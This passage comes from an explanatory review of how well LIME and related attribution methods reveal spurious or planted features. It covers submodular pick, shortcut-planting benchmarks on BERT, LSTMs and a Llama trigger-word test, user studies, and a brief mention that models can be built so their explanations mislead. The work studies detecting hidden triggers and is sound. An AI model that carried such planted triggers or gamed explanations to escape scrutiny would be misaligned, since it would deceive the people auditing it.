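This is 0.69 for one feature and 1.56 for two, so the best rule is to predict "positive" when a review contains at least two. In the validation data, 62.4% of positive reviews contain at least two and 73.6% of negative reviews contain at most one, so the rule is right 68% of the time without using any of the real words. In the test data, 26.4% of the reviews in each class contain at least two, so the rule is right exactly half the time. If five features favoured each class instead, counting them would give 66% accuracy on the validation data and 50% on the test data.

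A forest also uses the real words, and the noise matters most when those words don't clearly favour either class. If the words alone make a review 40% likely to be positive, one artificial feature that favours the positive class raises this to 57% and changes the prediction from negative to positive.

Equal validation accuracy matters because a forest that gets more of that accuracy from the artificial features must get less from real words, and only real words help on the test data. The two conditions therefore tend to select pairs in which the worse forest relies more on noise.

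### Submodular pick

A user won't read 320 explanations, so they need a small selection. Ribeiro and colleagues define the budget, $B$, as the number of explanations a user is willing to read. They compared choosing reviews at random with submodular pick, a procedure that looks for explanations that together cover the most important features.

The procedure starts with a matrix $W$ that has a row for each review and a column for each word. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute size of word $j$'s weight in the explanation of review $i$, or 0 if the explanation doesn't list the word. The overall importance of a word is the square root of its column total:

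$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_{ij}}$$

The coverage of a set of reviews $V$ is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$c(V,W,I)=\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}\left[\exists\, i\in V: W_{ij}>0\right]I_j$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each word counts once, no matter how many of the chosen explanations list it, so a second explanation with the same words adds nothing.

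Here is an invented matrix for four reviews, with a budget of two.

| Review | great | dull | plot | Artificial 1 | Artificial 2 | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| **Column total** | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.16 | |
| **Importance** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |

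Finding the best set exactly is impractical for large collections, so the procedure is greedy. It first takes review 1, which has the highest coverage. Review 4 has the next highest, but the user has already seen both of its words, so it would add nothing. Review 2 would add 0.5 and review 3 would add 0.4, so the procedure takes review 2 and stops with a coverage of 2.4.

The best pair is actually reviews 2 and 3, with a coverage of 2.6. That pair would show the user both artificial features, while the greedy pair shows only the first. The greedy choice can't be arbitrarily bad, however. Coverage is submodular, which means that adding a particular explanation to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set contained in it. For such functions, the greedy procedure always reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025),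 in *ExplainReduce*, give a tighter limit that depends on the budget:

$$1-\left(\frac{B-1}{B}\right)^{B}$$

The guarantee is 75% for two explanations and 67% for five, and it applies to coverage of LIME's weights. If LIME gives an artificial feature no weight in any review, no choice of reviews will reveal it.

Submodular pick reduces the number of explanations a person has to read, but it still has to compute an explanation of every review before choosing which ones to show. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes this as a major challenge for the method. Comparing two forests on 320 reviews, with 15,000 samples per explanation, takes 9.6 million model runs.

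### Words that are common and words that matter

LIME's importance score favours words that occur often. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) tested the score on two neural networks, one that classified the sentiment of short sentences and one that sorted posts into the 20 newsgroups. The researchers deleted words from each document in order of importance and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Deleting the highest-ranked words lowered that probability only slightly more than deleting random words, and the first few deletions lowered it no more than random ones did.

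They blame words such as "the" and "and", which collect many small weights. Averaging a word's weights over the explanations that list it gave a much better ranking, as did a score that lowers the importance of words whose weights are spread over many classes.

In the 2016 experiment, though, the preference for common words probably helped. An artificial feature appears in about 15% of the validation reviews, or 48 reviews. If LIME gave it a weight of 0.05 each time, its importance would be $\sqrt{2.4}\approx1.55$. A real word with a weight of 0.30 in three reviews would have an importance of 0.95. The averaging rule would instead rank the real word much higher, at 0.30 against 0.05. Submodular pick therefore works well for artificial features that are weak and frequent, but it could easily miss a rare, decisive one.

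### What the simulated user does

The user receives explanations of $B$ validation reviews and marks every artificial feature that appears in them as untrustworthy. The discounting rule from the second experiment then gives the number of each forest's validation predictions that depend on the marked features. The user chooses the forest with fewer such predictions, and the choice is correct if that forest has the higher test accuracy.

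Suppose the explanations reveal seven of the ten artificial features. If discounting those seven changes 41 of the first forest's 320 predictions and 18 of the second's, the user chooses the second. The three features that never appeared in an explanation do not affect the choice.

The simulated user reads $B$ explanations only to find out which features are bad, and a computer then does the count over the whole validation set. A person who read ten explanations would have to guess from those ten how often each model relied on the bad features.

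### The results

Over 800 runs, the user chose the right forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method at every budget, whichever way the reviews were chosen. LIME with submodular pick did best, and its advantage over LIME with random reviews was largest when the user saw only a few explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues left the Parzen method out of their graph because it was only slightly better than guessing. With 800 runs, the standard error of each success rate is at most 1.8 percentage points, so chance can't explain large differences between the methods.

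The greedy method probably missed artificial features for the same reason that it missed "dull". Each artificial feature affects only some of a forest's 30 trees, so it often changes a prediction only slightly.

Even a user who knew everything about the two forests might not have chosen correctly every time. If two equally good forests disagreed on 100 of the 400 test reviews, one would get at least 20 more right than the other about 6% of the time by chance. Because Ribeiro and colleagues kept training until they found a large gap in test accuracy, some of their pairs may have been equally good forests that differed by chance, and no explanation could have identified the "better" one.

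Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual Local Explanation for Black Box Classifiers*, repeated the experiment with a variant of LIME that also gives weights to pairs of words. The variant did slightly better than LIME with few explanations and slightly worse with many. The greedy method did worse than both. This supports the 2016 ranking, but the evidence may not be independent, because in the paper's table for the second experiment, the scores for random and greedy explanations match the 2016 figures to the decimal, and some are listed under a different classifier.

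Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020) report a less favourable result for LIME in *GraphLIME*. They added ten noisy features to two collections of linked scientific publications, Cora and Pubmed, and trained pairs of graph neural networks to classify the publications. Their simulated user saw 5 to 30 explanations, chosen by submodular pick, and preferred the network whose explanations contained fewer noisy features. Over 200 rounds, LIME was only slightly better than guessing. Their own method, GraphLIME, learns from a publication's neighbours in the network of publications instead of from altered copies. It did clearly better than LIME and improved as the user saw more explanations.

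Their design differs from the 2016 one in ways that could hurt LIME's results. The two networks had to differ by more than 5% in test accuracy but didn't have to be equally accurate on validation data, so the worse network wasn't necessarily the one that relied more on noise. Their user also counted noisy features in the explanations instead of predictions that depended on those features.

It is also unclear whether GraphLIME's explanations were more faithful. In a separate test on 200 publications, GraphLIME rarely listed a noisy feature, while LIME usually listed between one and four. Huang and colleagues treat this as an advantage of GraphLIME because they regard the noisy features as useless. But they don't show that the networks ignored these features, and if a network used one, a faithful explanation should include it.

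### From choosing a model to trusting one

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that judgements based on LIME explanations are good indicators of how well a model will generalise. Their experiment supports this for pairs of models like theirs, but several aspects of the design make the task easier than deciding whether to trust a model in practice.

The simulated user recognises every artificial feature. Someone with that knowledge might not need explanations, because they could distribute the ten features at random across the validation reviews, with each appearing equally often in both classes, and see which forest lost more accuracy. This would nearly recreate the test conditions and would probably be a difficult baseline to beat. The published code in *lime experiments* creates the pairs of forests in one step and compares them in another, so a researcher could add this baseline for the same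 pairs.

The user is more fairly interpreted as someone who would recognise a bad feature on sight but couldn't have listed it beforehand. This fits the newsgroup headers well, since few people would think to check for "Posting" until an explanation showed it to them. It doesn't cover users who see a bad feature and find it reasonable.

The user also has only two models to choose between, so guessing is right half the time. A user who knew the answer for 60% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest would be right 80% of the time. Choosing correctly requires only that the explanations rank the two models in the right order. Suppose 60 of one forest's predictions depend on noise and 30 of the other's do, but a user relying on the explanations counts only 20 and 10. The user would pick the right forest but underestimate the problem by two-thirds in both. With only the second forest to judge,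 the same user might decide that ten bad predictions out of 320 were acceptable.

In practice, candidate models rarely have identical validation accuracy, and when their accuracy differs, the one that avoids spurious features isn't always better. For example, one model might score 85% on validation data but 80% in use, where a spurious feature helps it less, while another uses no spurious features and scores 75% in both. The simulated user would choose the second model, even though it is less accurate in use. A person would have to weigh its lower validation score against its cleaner explanations, and the experiment gives no evidence about how well explanations support that decision.

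Both models in each pair were also random forests, which makes their explanations easier to compare. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* reports that models of the same type trained on the same data split ranked features identically, while models of different types often disagreed. Someone choosing between a random forest and a logistic regression would see many differences in the explanations that are unrelated to spurious features.

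### Spurious features that come in groups

The ten artificial features are separate signals, but real spurious features often occur together, as "Posting" and "Host" do when they come from the same header line. LIME deletes words independently, so many of its altered copies contain only one of them, a combination that might never have appeared in the classifier's training data. *Regional Explanations* (2026) identifies ignoring dependence between features as one reason LIME's explanations can be inconsistent.

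Suppose a classifier predicts atheism if a post contains either "Posting" or "Host". For a post containing both, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives each word a weight of 0.5 when the neighbourhood is very wide, whereas a word that decided the prediction alone would get 1. If an explanation showed only "Posting" and the user marked it as untrustworthy, deleting it wouldn't change the prediction, because "Host" would still be there. The user would wrongly conclude that the classifier didn't depend on the header.

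A spurious signal can also be spread across so many words that none stands out. Each of the ten artificial features appears in 10% of one class and 20% of the other. If 250 words each appeared in 14% of one class and 16% of the other, counting them would classify about 67% of the validation reviews correctly, nearly the same as counting the ten artificial features. But each word would multiply the odds by only 1.14, compared with 2 for an artificial feature, and an average review would contain 37 or 38 of them. An explanation limited to ten words could show only a fraction of this signal, and a reader would have little reason to suspect any of the words. An author's style or the habits of a particular website could produce a pattern like this.

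### How many explanations a user has to read

The experiment does provide good evidence that it matters which explanations a user sees when the user will read only a few. Part of the reason is that LIME can list an artificial feature only if the review contains it, and an average validation review contains 1.5 of the ten. With $B$ reviews chosen at random, the user could see an average of $10\,(1-0.85^B)$ different artificial features. The last column of the table assumes that LIME lists a feature in only half of the reviews that contain it.

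| Explanations read | Artificial features present in the reviews | Features seen if LIME lists half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| 30 | 9.9 | 9.0 |

A user who reads five random explanations will miss about half or more of the artificial features. By 30 explanations, random choice finds nearly all of them, so submodular pick can add little. It can do much better than random choice when the user reads only a few explanations. If all ten features favour the same class, about five of the 320 reviews will contain at least five of them, and a few well-chosen reviews could show the user most of the ten.

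Other experiments suggest that a small, well-chosen set of explanations can be informative. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), simulated users applied explanations of a few predictions to new cases from census and hospital data. Submodular pick greatly increased the share of cases the explanations covered without making them less precise. Seppäläinen and colleagues chose explanations by how well their surrogates reproduced the model's outputs, not by which features they covered. On many of their 12 datasets, five surrogates reproduced the outputs about as well as 500. On census data, their method matched or beat submodular pick on this measure.

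However, imitating a model's outputs is a different goal from finding all its bad features. Their datasets also had at most a few dozen features, far fewer than a collection of reviews has. With text, a handful of explanations may describe the model's usual behaviour and still omit a feature that matters in a few documents. In their study of uncertainty in LIME, Zhang and colleagues found that a model can look more or less credible depending on which data point the user examines.

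The number of explanations needed therefore depends on how common the spurious feature is. A feature that appears in 1% of reviews has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of ten, and a user would have to read 69 for an even chance of seeing it. Submodular pick might not find it sooner, because a word that appears in only three of 320 reviews has few chances to build up a high importance score.

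## Finding a planted signal that the user does not know about

The simulated user in the 2016 experiment with noisy features knew which features were bad, but an engineer who receives a trained model usually doesn't. An explanation can reveal an unknown fault only if it highlights the feature responsible and the engineer realises that the model shouldn't use it. Researchers test the first condition by planting a feature in the training data, making sure that the model uses it, and checking whether explanations highlight it.

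### Forcing a model to use the planted feature

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) give the example of X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. If the centre prints a timestamp in the corner of its images, a model may learn to treat the timestamp as a sign of cancer. Or it may ignore the timestamp and learn only from the tumours, so planting a feature doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier benchmark of dog and bird pictures. The benchmark counted only the background as correct, but a model trained on those pictures was also highly accurate when it saw only the animals.

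They solve this by weakening the old signal before adding a new one. They keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, which limits the expected accuracy of any model that uses only the original image to the larger of $r$ and $1-r$. They then add the new signal, such as a watermark on every image whose new label is positive. With $r=0.5$, only the watermark predicts the label, so a model that is right 95% of the time must be using it.

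The correct explanation covers the whole region where a watermark could appear, even in an image without one, because the absence of a watermark is evidence for the negative class. If $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, $F$ is this region and $D$ is the number of pixels, the region's share of the explanation is

$$\text{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

and should be close to 1.

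Zhou, Ribeiro and colleagues trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species. Each network's data contained one of five planted artefacts: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noisy pixels or a watermark. About 70 networks were more than 95% accurate, and the researchers explained these with LIME, SHAP and three methods that use the network's gradients or internal responses. SHAP did best, giving an average of 69% of its total score to the correct region when that region covered 40% of the image. A random map would give it 40%. No method consistently gave nearly all of its score to the correct region. The paper shows LIME's results only as graphs.

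The measure is strict because small scores outside the region add up. Suppose the region covers a tenth of the image and its pixels have an average score of 0.5, while noise in the other pixels averages 0.05. The region's share of the total score is then only $0.05/(0.05+0.045)\approx53\%$, although anyone looking at the map would see that it highlights the right region.

The region's share should also grow during training, because the network's reliance on the artefact must rise as its accuracy rises. It grew consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. The trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations, which is harder to excuse than the previous result.

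The methods were also often better at detecting a watermark than its absence. LIME can cover a watermark and record the effect, but it can't easily add a missing watermark, or a word that a review doesn't contain.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real model. Developers would train a model that has to use a known feature, then check that the method highlights that feature.

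### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted invented words in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used three kinds of shortcut. Call the invented words A, B and C:

- Single word: A means one class and B means the other.
- Word in context: A and B have these meanings only if C is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: A before B means one class, and B before A means the other.

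They made each training set 20% larger by copying real texts, inserting a shortcut into each copy and setting the label to match it. For the two-word shortcuts, they also put single invented words into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that one word alone did not predict the label.

Bastings and colleagues trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word. To check that the models had learned the shortcuts, the researchers tested them on texts where only the shortcut determined the label. Every model trained on the mixed data was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%.

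The table shows LIME's precision with 3,000 samples per explanation. Precision is the share of planted words among LIME's top one or two words, depending on how many words the shortcut has. For the LSTM, a random ranking scored 0.10 or less.

| Texts | Model | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Short film reviews | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
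| Long film reviews | BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Long film reviews | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Wikipedia comments | BERT | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Wikipedia comments | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

When a single word decided the label, LIME almost always found it. With two words, a precision of 0.59 is poor, because LIME can score 0.5 by finding one word and missing the other every time. These figures are for a version of LIME that replaces words with a placeholder for unknown words. Deleting words instead, as the 2016 version does, gave worse results on average. For BERT on short reviews, deletion lowered the precision for a word in context from 0.88 to 0.63.

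LIME sometimes ranked the second word of an ordered pair very low. For the LSTM on Wikipedia comments, a reader would have to go down to the 33rd word on average to find both words, hardly better than the 36th in a random ranking. Assuming LIME always ranked one of the two at the top, the other averaged about 48th place whenever LIME missed it, in comments of roughly 53 words. The ranking puts the words that most favour the prediction first, so words with negative weights end up near the bottom. LIME may therefore have given many of the missed words a sizeable negative weight, and a user who also looked at the most negative words could have found them.

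The best method for BERT scored each word by the size of its gradient, ignoring the sign. Its precision was 0.99 or higher in seven of nine conditions and never below 0.87. On the LSTM, the same method's precision was only about 0.5 in six of the nine. A dry run of a method on one type of model is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

The closest test on a newer language model is Lee and colleagues' trigger-word test on Llama, in which LIME gave most of its total score to non-trigger words. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) inserted a shortcut into film reviews and compared LIME with Integrated Gradients and a method called HTA. It also explained negative reviews without the shortcut, and in one of these HTA gave its highest score, 0.869, to the "10" in "Rating: 4/10". The rating may be an unplanted shortcut, since earlier work cited by Bastings and colleagues found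 that BERT classifiers largely ignore a review's text when the review states a numerical rating.

Invented words stand out as soon as an explanation lists them, but an ordinary word might not. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. Some researchers read a network's attention weights, which it uses to combine information from different words, as explanations. In this classifier, articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs. Even if the share had been much higher, a user who saw "the" highlighted could easily have dismissed it as noise.

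### When nobody names the signal

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case of an engineer who has to approve a model without knowing what might be wrong with it. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In the training data, one class carried a planted signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

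They checked whether each model relied on the signal by adding it to images that lacked it and that the model hadn't already put in the planted class. The model's spurious score is the share of these images that it then assigned to that class. A model counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The paper tests four gradient-based attribution methods, but not LIME. It compares their maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods for hand X-rays.

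| Maps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on images with the signal, against a map of the signal alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and clean models, both on images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty and clean models, both on images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row covers an engineer who knows the signal and chooses images that contain it. The maps highlighted the tag fairly well but failed on the blur, even though the models depended on it just as much. A person also sees a blurred background as part of the photograph, so a map that highlighted it might not make them suspicious.

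The second row represents an engineer who doesn't know the signal and looks only at ordinary images. High similarity means the faulty model's maps look normal. For the tag, one method scored 0.75 and the other three scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so most of the maps differed. But the difference is of little use to an engineer who has no clean copy of the model for comparison, and two clean models might also differ. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these maps don't reveal reliance on an unknown tag.

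An attribution map can't highlight a planted signal that isn't in the image being explained. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a patch planted in the training images of a classifier meant to recognise sheep. A heatmap of a misclassified test image without the patch did not reveal it. The paper's method traces a prediction back to pixels in the training images, and it gave the patch more importance as the model relied on it more.

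Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms. When they added the tag to dog photographs, the gradient maps of clean models had a similarity of 0.76 to a map of the tag alone, compared with 0.71 for faulty models. An engineer would see the tag highlighted in both cases and could wrongly reject a sound model. Some of this sensitivity may be real, as with Clark and colleagues' watermarks, because a low spurious score means only that the tag rarely changes the predicted class.

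One of their side experiments is relevant to LIME, which scores whole segments of an image. They ran several segmentation algorithms on images with planted signals. The algorithms isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur. If a segment contains both a tag and part of a hand, LIME's score doesn't show which of them mattered.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. People who saw only a faulty model's predictions gave it a median of 4. Those who also saw attribution maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible spurious signals. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The median fell below 3 only in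 the group that was both warned and given a method that measures how much a model depends on named concepts, such as the tag itself.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations may contain more information about unknown signals than Adebayo's measures suggest. They object that similarity scores have no natural baseline. In their test with artificial heatmaps, a perfect set scored 1.000 on Adebayo's measure for known signals and pure noise scored 0.965, so a reader couldn't tell from the scores alone that the noise was worthless.

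Their alternative replaces the engineer with a second classifier, which takes an explanation and predicts whether it came from a faulty or a clean model. For each planted signal, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks to recognise simple shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and scored it by its accuracy on the other 60 networks. A score of 0.5 means the classifier found no useful information in the explanations.

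The table shows results for Integrated Gradients heatmaps. The last column covers the hardest images, which have no planted signal and belong to classes that never had it in training.

| Shapes | Planted signal | All images | Hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Square | 0.799 | 0.590 |
| Flat | Stripe | 0.831 | 0.689 |
| Flat | Noise | 0.717 | 0.610 |
| Three-dimensional | Square | 1.000 | 1.000 |
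| Three-dimensional | Stripe | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Three-dimensional | Noise | 0.987 | 0.984 |

On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier could identify a faulty model almost perfectly from a single heatmap, even one that would not be expected to show the signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in such heatmaps that would alert a person.

The two studies differ mainly in the information available for detecting the fault. Adebayo's engineer has one model and no examples of the fault. Cardozo's classifier was trained on 140 correctly labelled networks, and the faulty ones all had the same planted signal. The signal is therefore unknown only in the sense that the classifier was not given a description of it. The classifier may also have learned any other consistent difference between networks trained on the two kinds of data. The high scores are good evidence that a fault leaves traces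 in explanations, but someone who already had 70 examples of models with a particular fault would probably not need an explanation to discover it.

### Why some scores cannot settle the question

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs:

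$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A feature attribution method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are linear in this sense.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output changes when a feature moves slightly from its current value, and has only the scores to go by. Sensitivity is the probability that the user's test flags a model whose output does change, and specificity is the probability that it clears a model whose output doesn't. Both are worst cases over all the models under consideration. The theorem states that

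$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the test can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

The theorem requires some baseline inputs to be outside the small range the user is asking about. It also requires a model class rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second requirement, but linear models don't.

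An invented example with a single feature shows the problem. The feature is the brightness of a watermark, its current value is 0.5, and its baseline is 0. Because it is the only feature, completeness requires its score to equal the model's output at 0.5 minus the output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output between 0.4 and 0.6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | Stays at 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | Rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 |
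| C | 0.2 | Stays at 0.7 | 0.5 |

Models A and B have the same score, but only B responds to small changes in brightness, so no rule based on the score can reliably separate them. A and C behave identically near the current value but have different scores.

The scores do correctly show the effect of removing the watermark altogether, which would lower C's output by 0.5 and leave the other two unchanged. Engineers often want to know this about a watermark, and the theorem doesn't cover it here because the range in question would then include the baseline. The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a planted word has only two, present and absent.

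LIME is neither complete nor linear in this sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't make LIME reliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested LIME on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. The task was to find features for which a small change had an unusually large effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing almost everywhere. LIME and the simple gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The tests used an unusual version of LIME, with only 100 samples and, according to the paper's formula, no intercept. Without an intercept, a feature that the model ignores can get a non-zero weight, which would make this task harder for LIME.

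Adebayo and colleagues cite several studies showing that people can also deliberately build models whose explanations mislead, though nobody designed the models in these tests to deceive.

### Querying the model directly

If the user can name the suspected feature, the simplest solution is to change it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes. Suppose the user tries $n$ random changes of size up to $\delta$, wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$, and knows that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the feature. The test never flags a model that ignores the feature, and its sensitivity is

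$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five runs give a sensitivity of $1-0.6^5\approx92\%$. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs, compared with the 15,000 that LIME used for each explanation in 2016. They designed this test to work for any model that meets the condition on $L$, and a test that exploits a particular model's structure could need far fewer runs.

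A user can't find out which feature to suspect by doing more runs. Adebayo's spurious score, which comes from querying the model directly, separates faulty models from clean ones very well, but only because the researchers knew which tag to add.

*UNMASK* (2026) looks for candidate signals in the training data rather than in explanations. It first searches for attributes that change the probability of a label, then tests which of them the text classifier relies on. In the newsgroup example, counting words by class would have turned up "Posting", which occurs almost only in the atheism posts. Deleting the word from those posts and rerunning the classifier would then have shown how many predictions changed.

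## Whether simulated users behave like people

The simulated users in the 2016 paper recognised every untrustworthy word and applied the same arithmetic to every explanation, whereas people may overlook a word, misread a weight or accept a prediction without looking at the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore followed their simulations with three experiments with people, and later researchers compared simulated and real users directly.

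### The human experiments of 2016

One experiment repeated the choice between two models with crowd workers who knew something about religion but weren't experts in machine learning. The workers compared the newsgroup classifier with a version trained without many of the words that don't generalise. The second version was more accurate on the separately collected web pages (69.0% against 57.3%) but less accurate on the original test posts (88.6% against 94.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

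Each worker saw both classifiers' explanations of six posts side by side, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Four conditions, with 100 workers each, combined LIME or greedy explanations with random or submodular pick. Workers did well in all four, but they did better with LIME than with greedy explanations and better with submodular than with random pick, as the simulated user had.

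This is the paper's best evidence that its simulated ranking holds for people, but the task was favourable. The two classifiers differed by words that a person had already picked out as irrelevant, so other people were likely to spot them too. The study also had no group that saw the posts and predictions without explanations. Such a group might have done worse than guessing, because the two classifiers must have agreed on at least 82% of the test posts, given their test scores, and the worse one was right more often where they disagreed.

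Crowd workers removed words from the worse classifier in three rounds. Ten workers each read ten explanations, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately on each worker's choices. Five new workers then cleaned each of those ten classifiers, and five more cleaned each of the resulting 50, producing 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. The improvement on the web pages, which the workers didn't know existed, was larger with submodular pick than with random pick.

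This result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanations. If LIME had listed words that the classifier ignored, deleting them would have changed little. But all 250 classifiers build on the first choices of ten people, and nobody tried the same exercise with a simpler aid, such as word counts for each class.

In the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, with snow behind every wolf and none of the huskies. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked,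 then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same photographs.

The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25. This is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few students. If seven students changed their minds about trust, and changes in either direction were equally likely, all seven would move the same way only 1.6% of the time.

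A bigger problem is that no control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Hearing the same questions again may have been enough to make some students suspicious. The students also saw only a bad classifier, so anything that lowered their trust, including general doubt about AI, counted as a success. And the bias was extreme, since a large, visible patch of snow decided every prediction.

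### Seeing a fault without rejecting the model

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested people on sound models as well as faulty ones. They first checked whether attribution methods could reveal a model's reliance on a spurious background. They trained a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest, and it was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone. For each of 15 methods, they compared maps of the full pictures with a reference map that gave importance only to the background. The maps did show the fault, with a structural similarity to the reference of 0.88 for LIME and between 0.78 and 0.98 for the other methods.

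They then asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and maps from three gradient-based methods, but no LIME explanations. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for a sound model and for one trained on images with a different background for each breed.

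| Attribution method | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People clearly preferred the sound model when the explanations came from the plain gradient or from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher, at 3.05 compared with 2.81 for the sound model. A study that included only the faulty model would have missed this, because a rating of 3.05 on its own makes people look suitably cautious.

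People were unsure whether to recommend the model that relied on backgrounds. Most said its maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended it. They rejected other faulty models much more firmly, including one trained on random labels, mainly because those models predicted the wrong breeds. People saw fewer wrong predictions from the model that relied on backgrounds, because the test photographs had the same planted backgrounds as the training data.

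The 2016 simulated user discounts a bad feature as soon as it appears in an explanation, but these participants seem to have treated an odd map as one consideration among several and given more weight to an obviously wrong answer. Adebayo and colleagues point out that this may be partly because people can recognise dog breeds themselves. They might pay more attention to the maps in a task where they couldn't check the answers.

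### Training an algorithm to take the user's place

A fixed rule also can't learn from experience how to use an explanation. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replaced it with a machine-learning model, which they call an agent. Their method, SimEvals, gives the agent the same information that a participant in a study would see, such as a row of data and its LIME scores, along with the right answers to a set of practice questions. The agent's accuracy on new questions measures how much useful information the explanation contains for that task. They tried three tasks:

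- Forward simulation: predict the explained model's output.
- Counterfactual reasoning: predict whether the output will rise if a particular feature increases.
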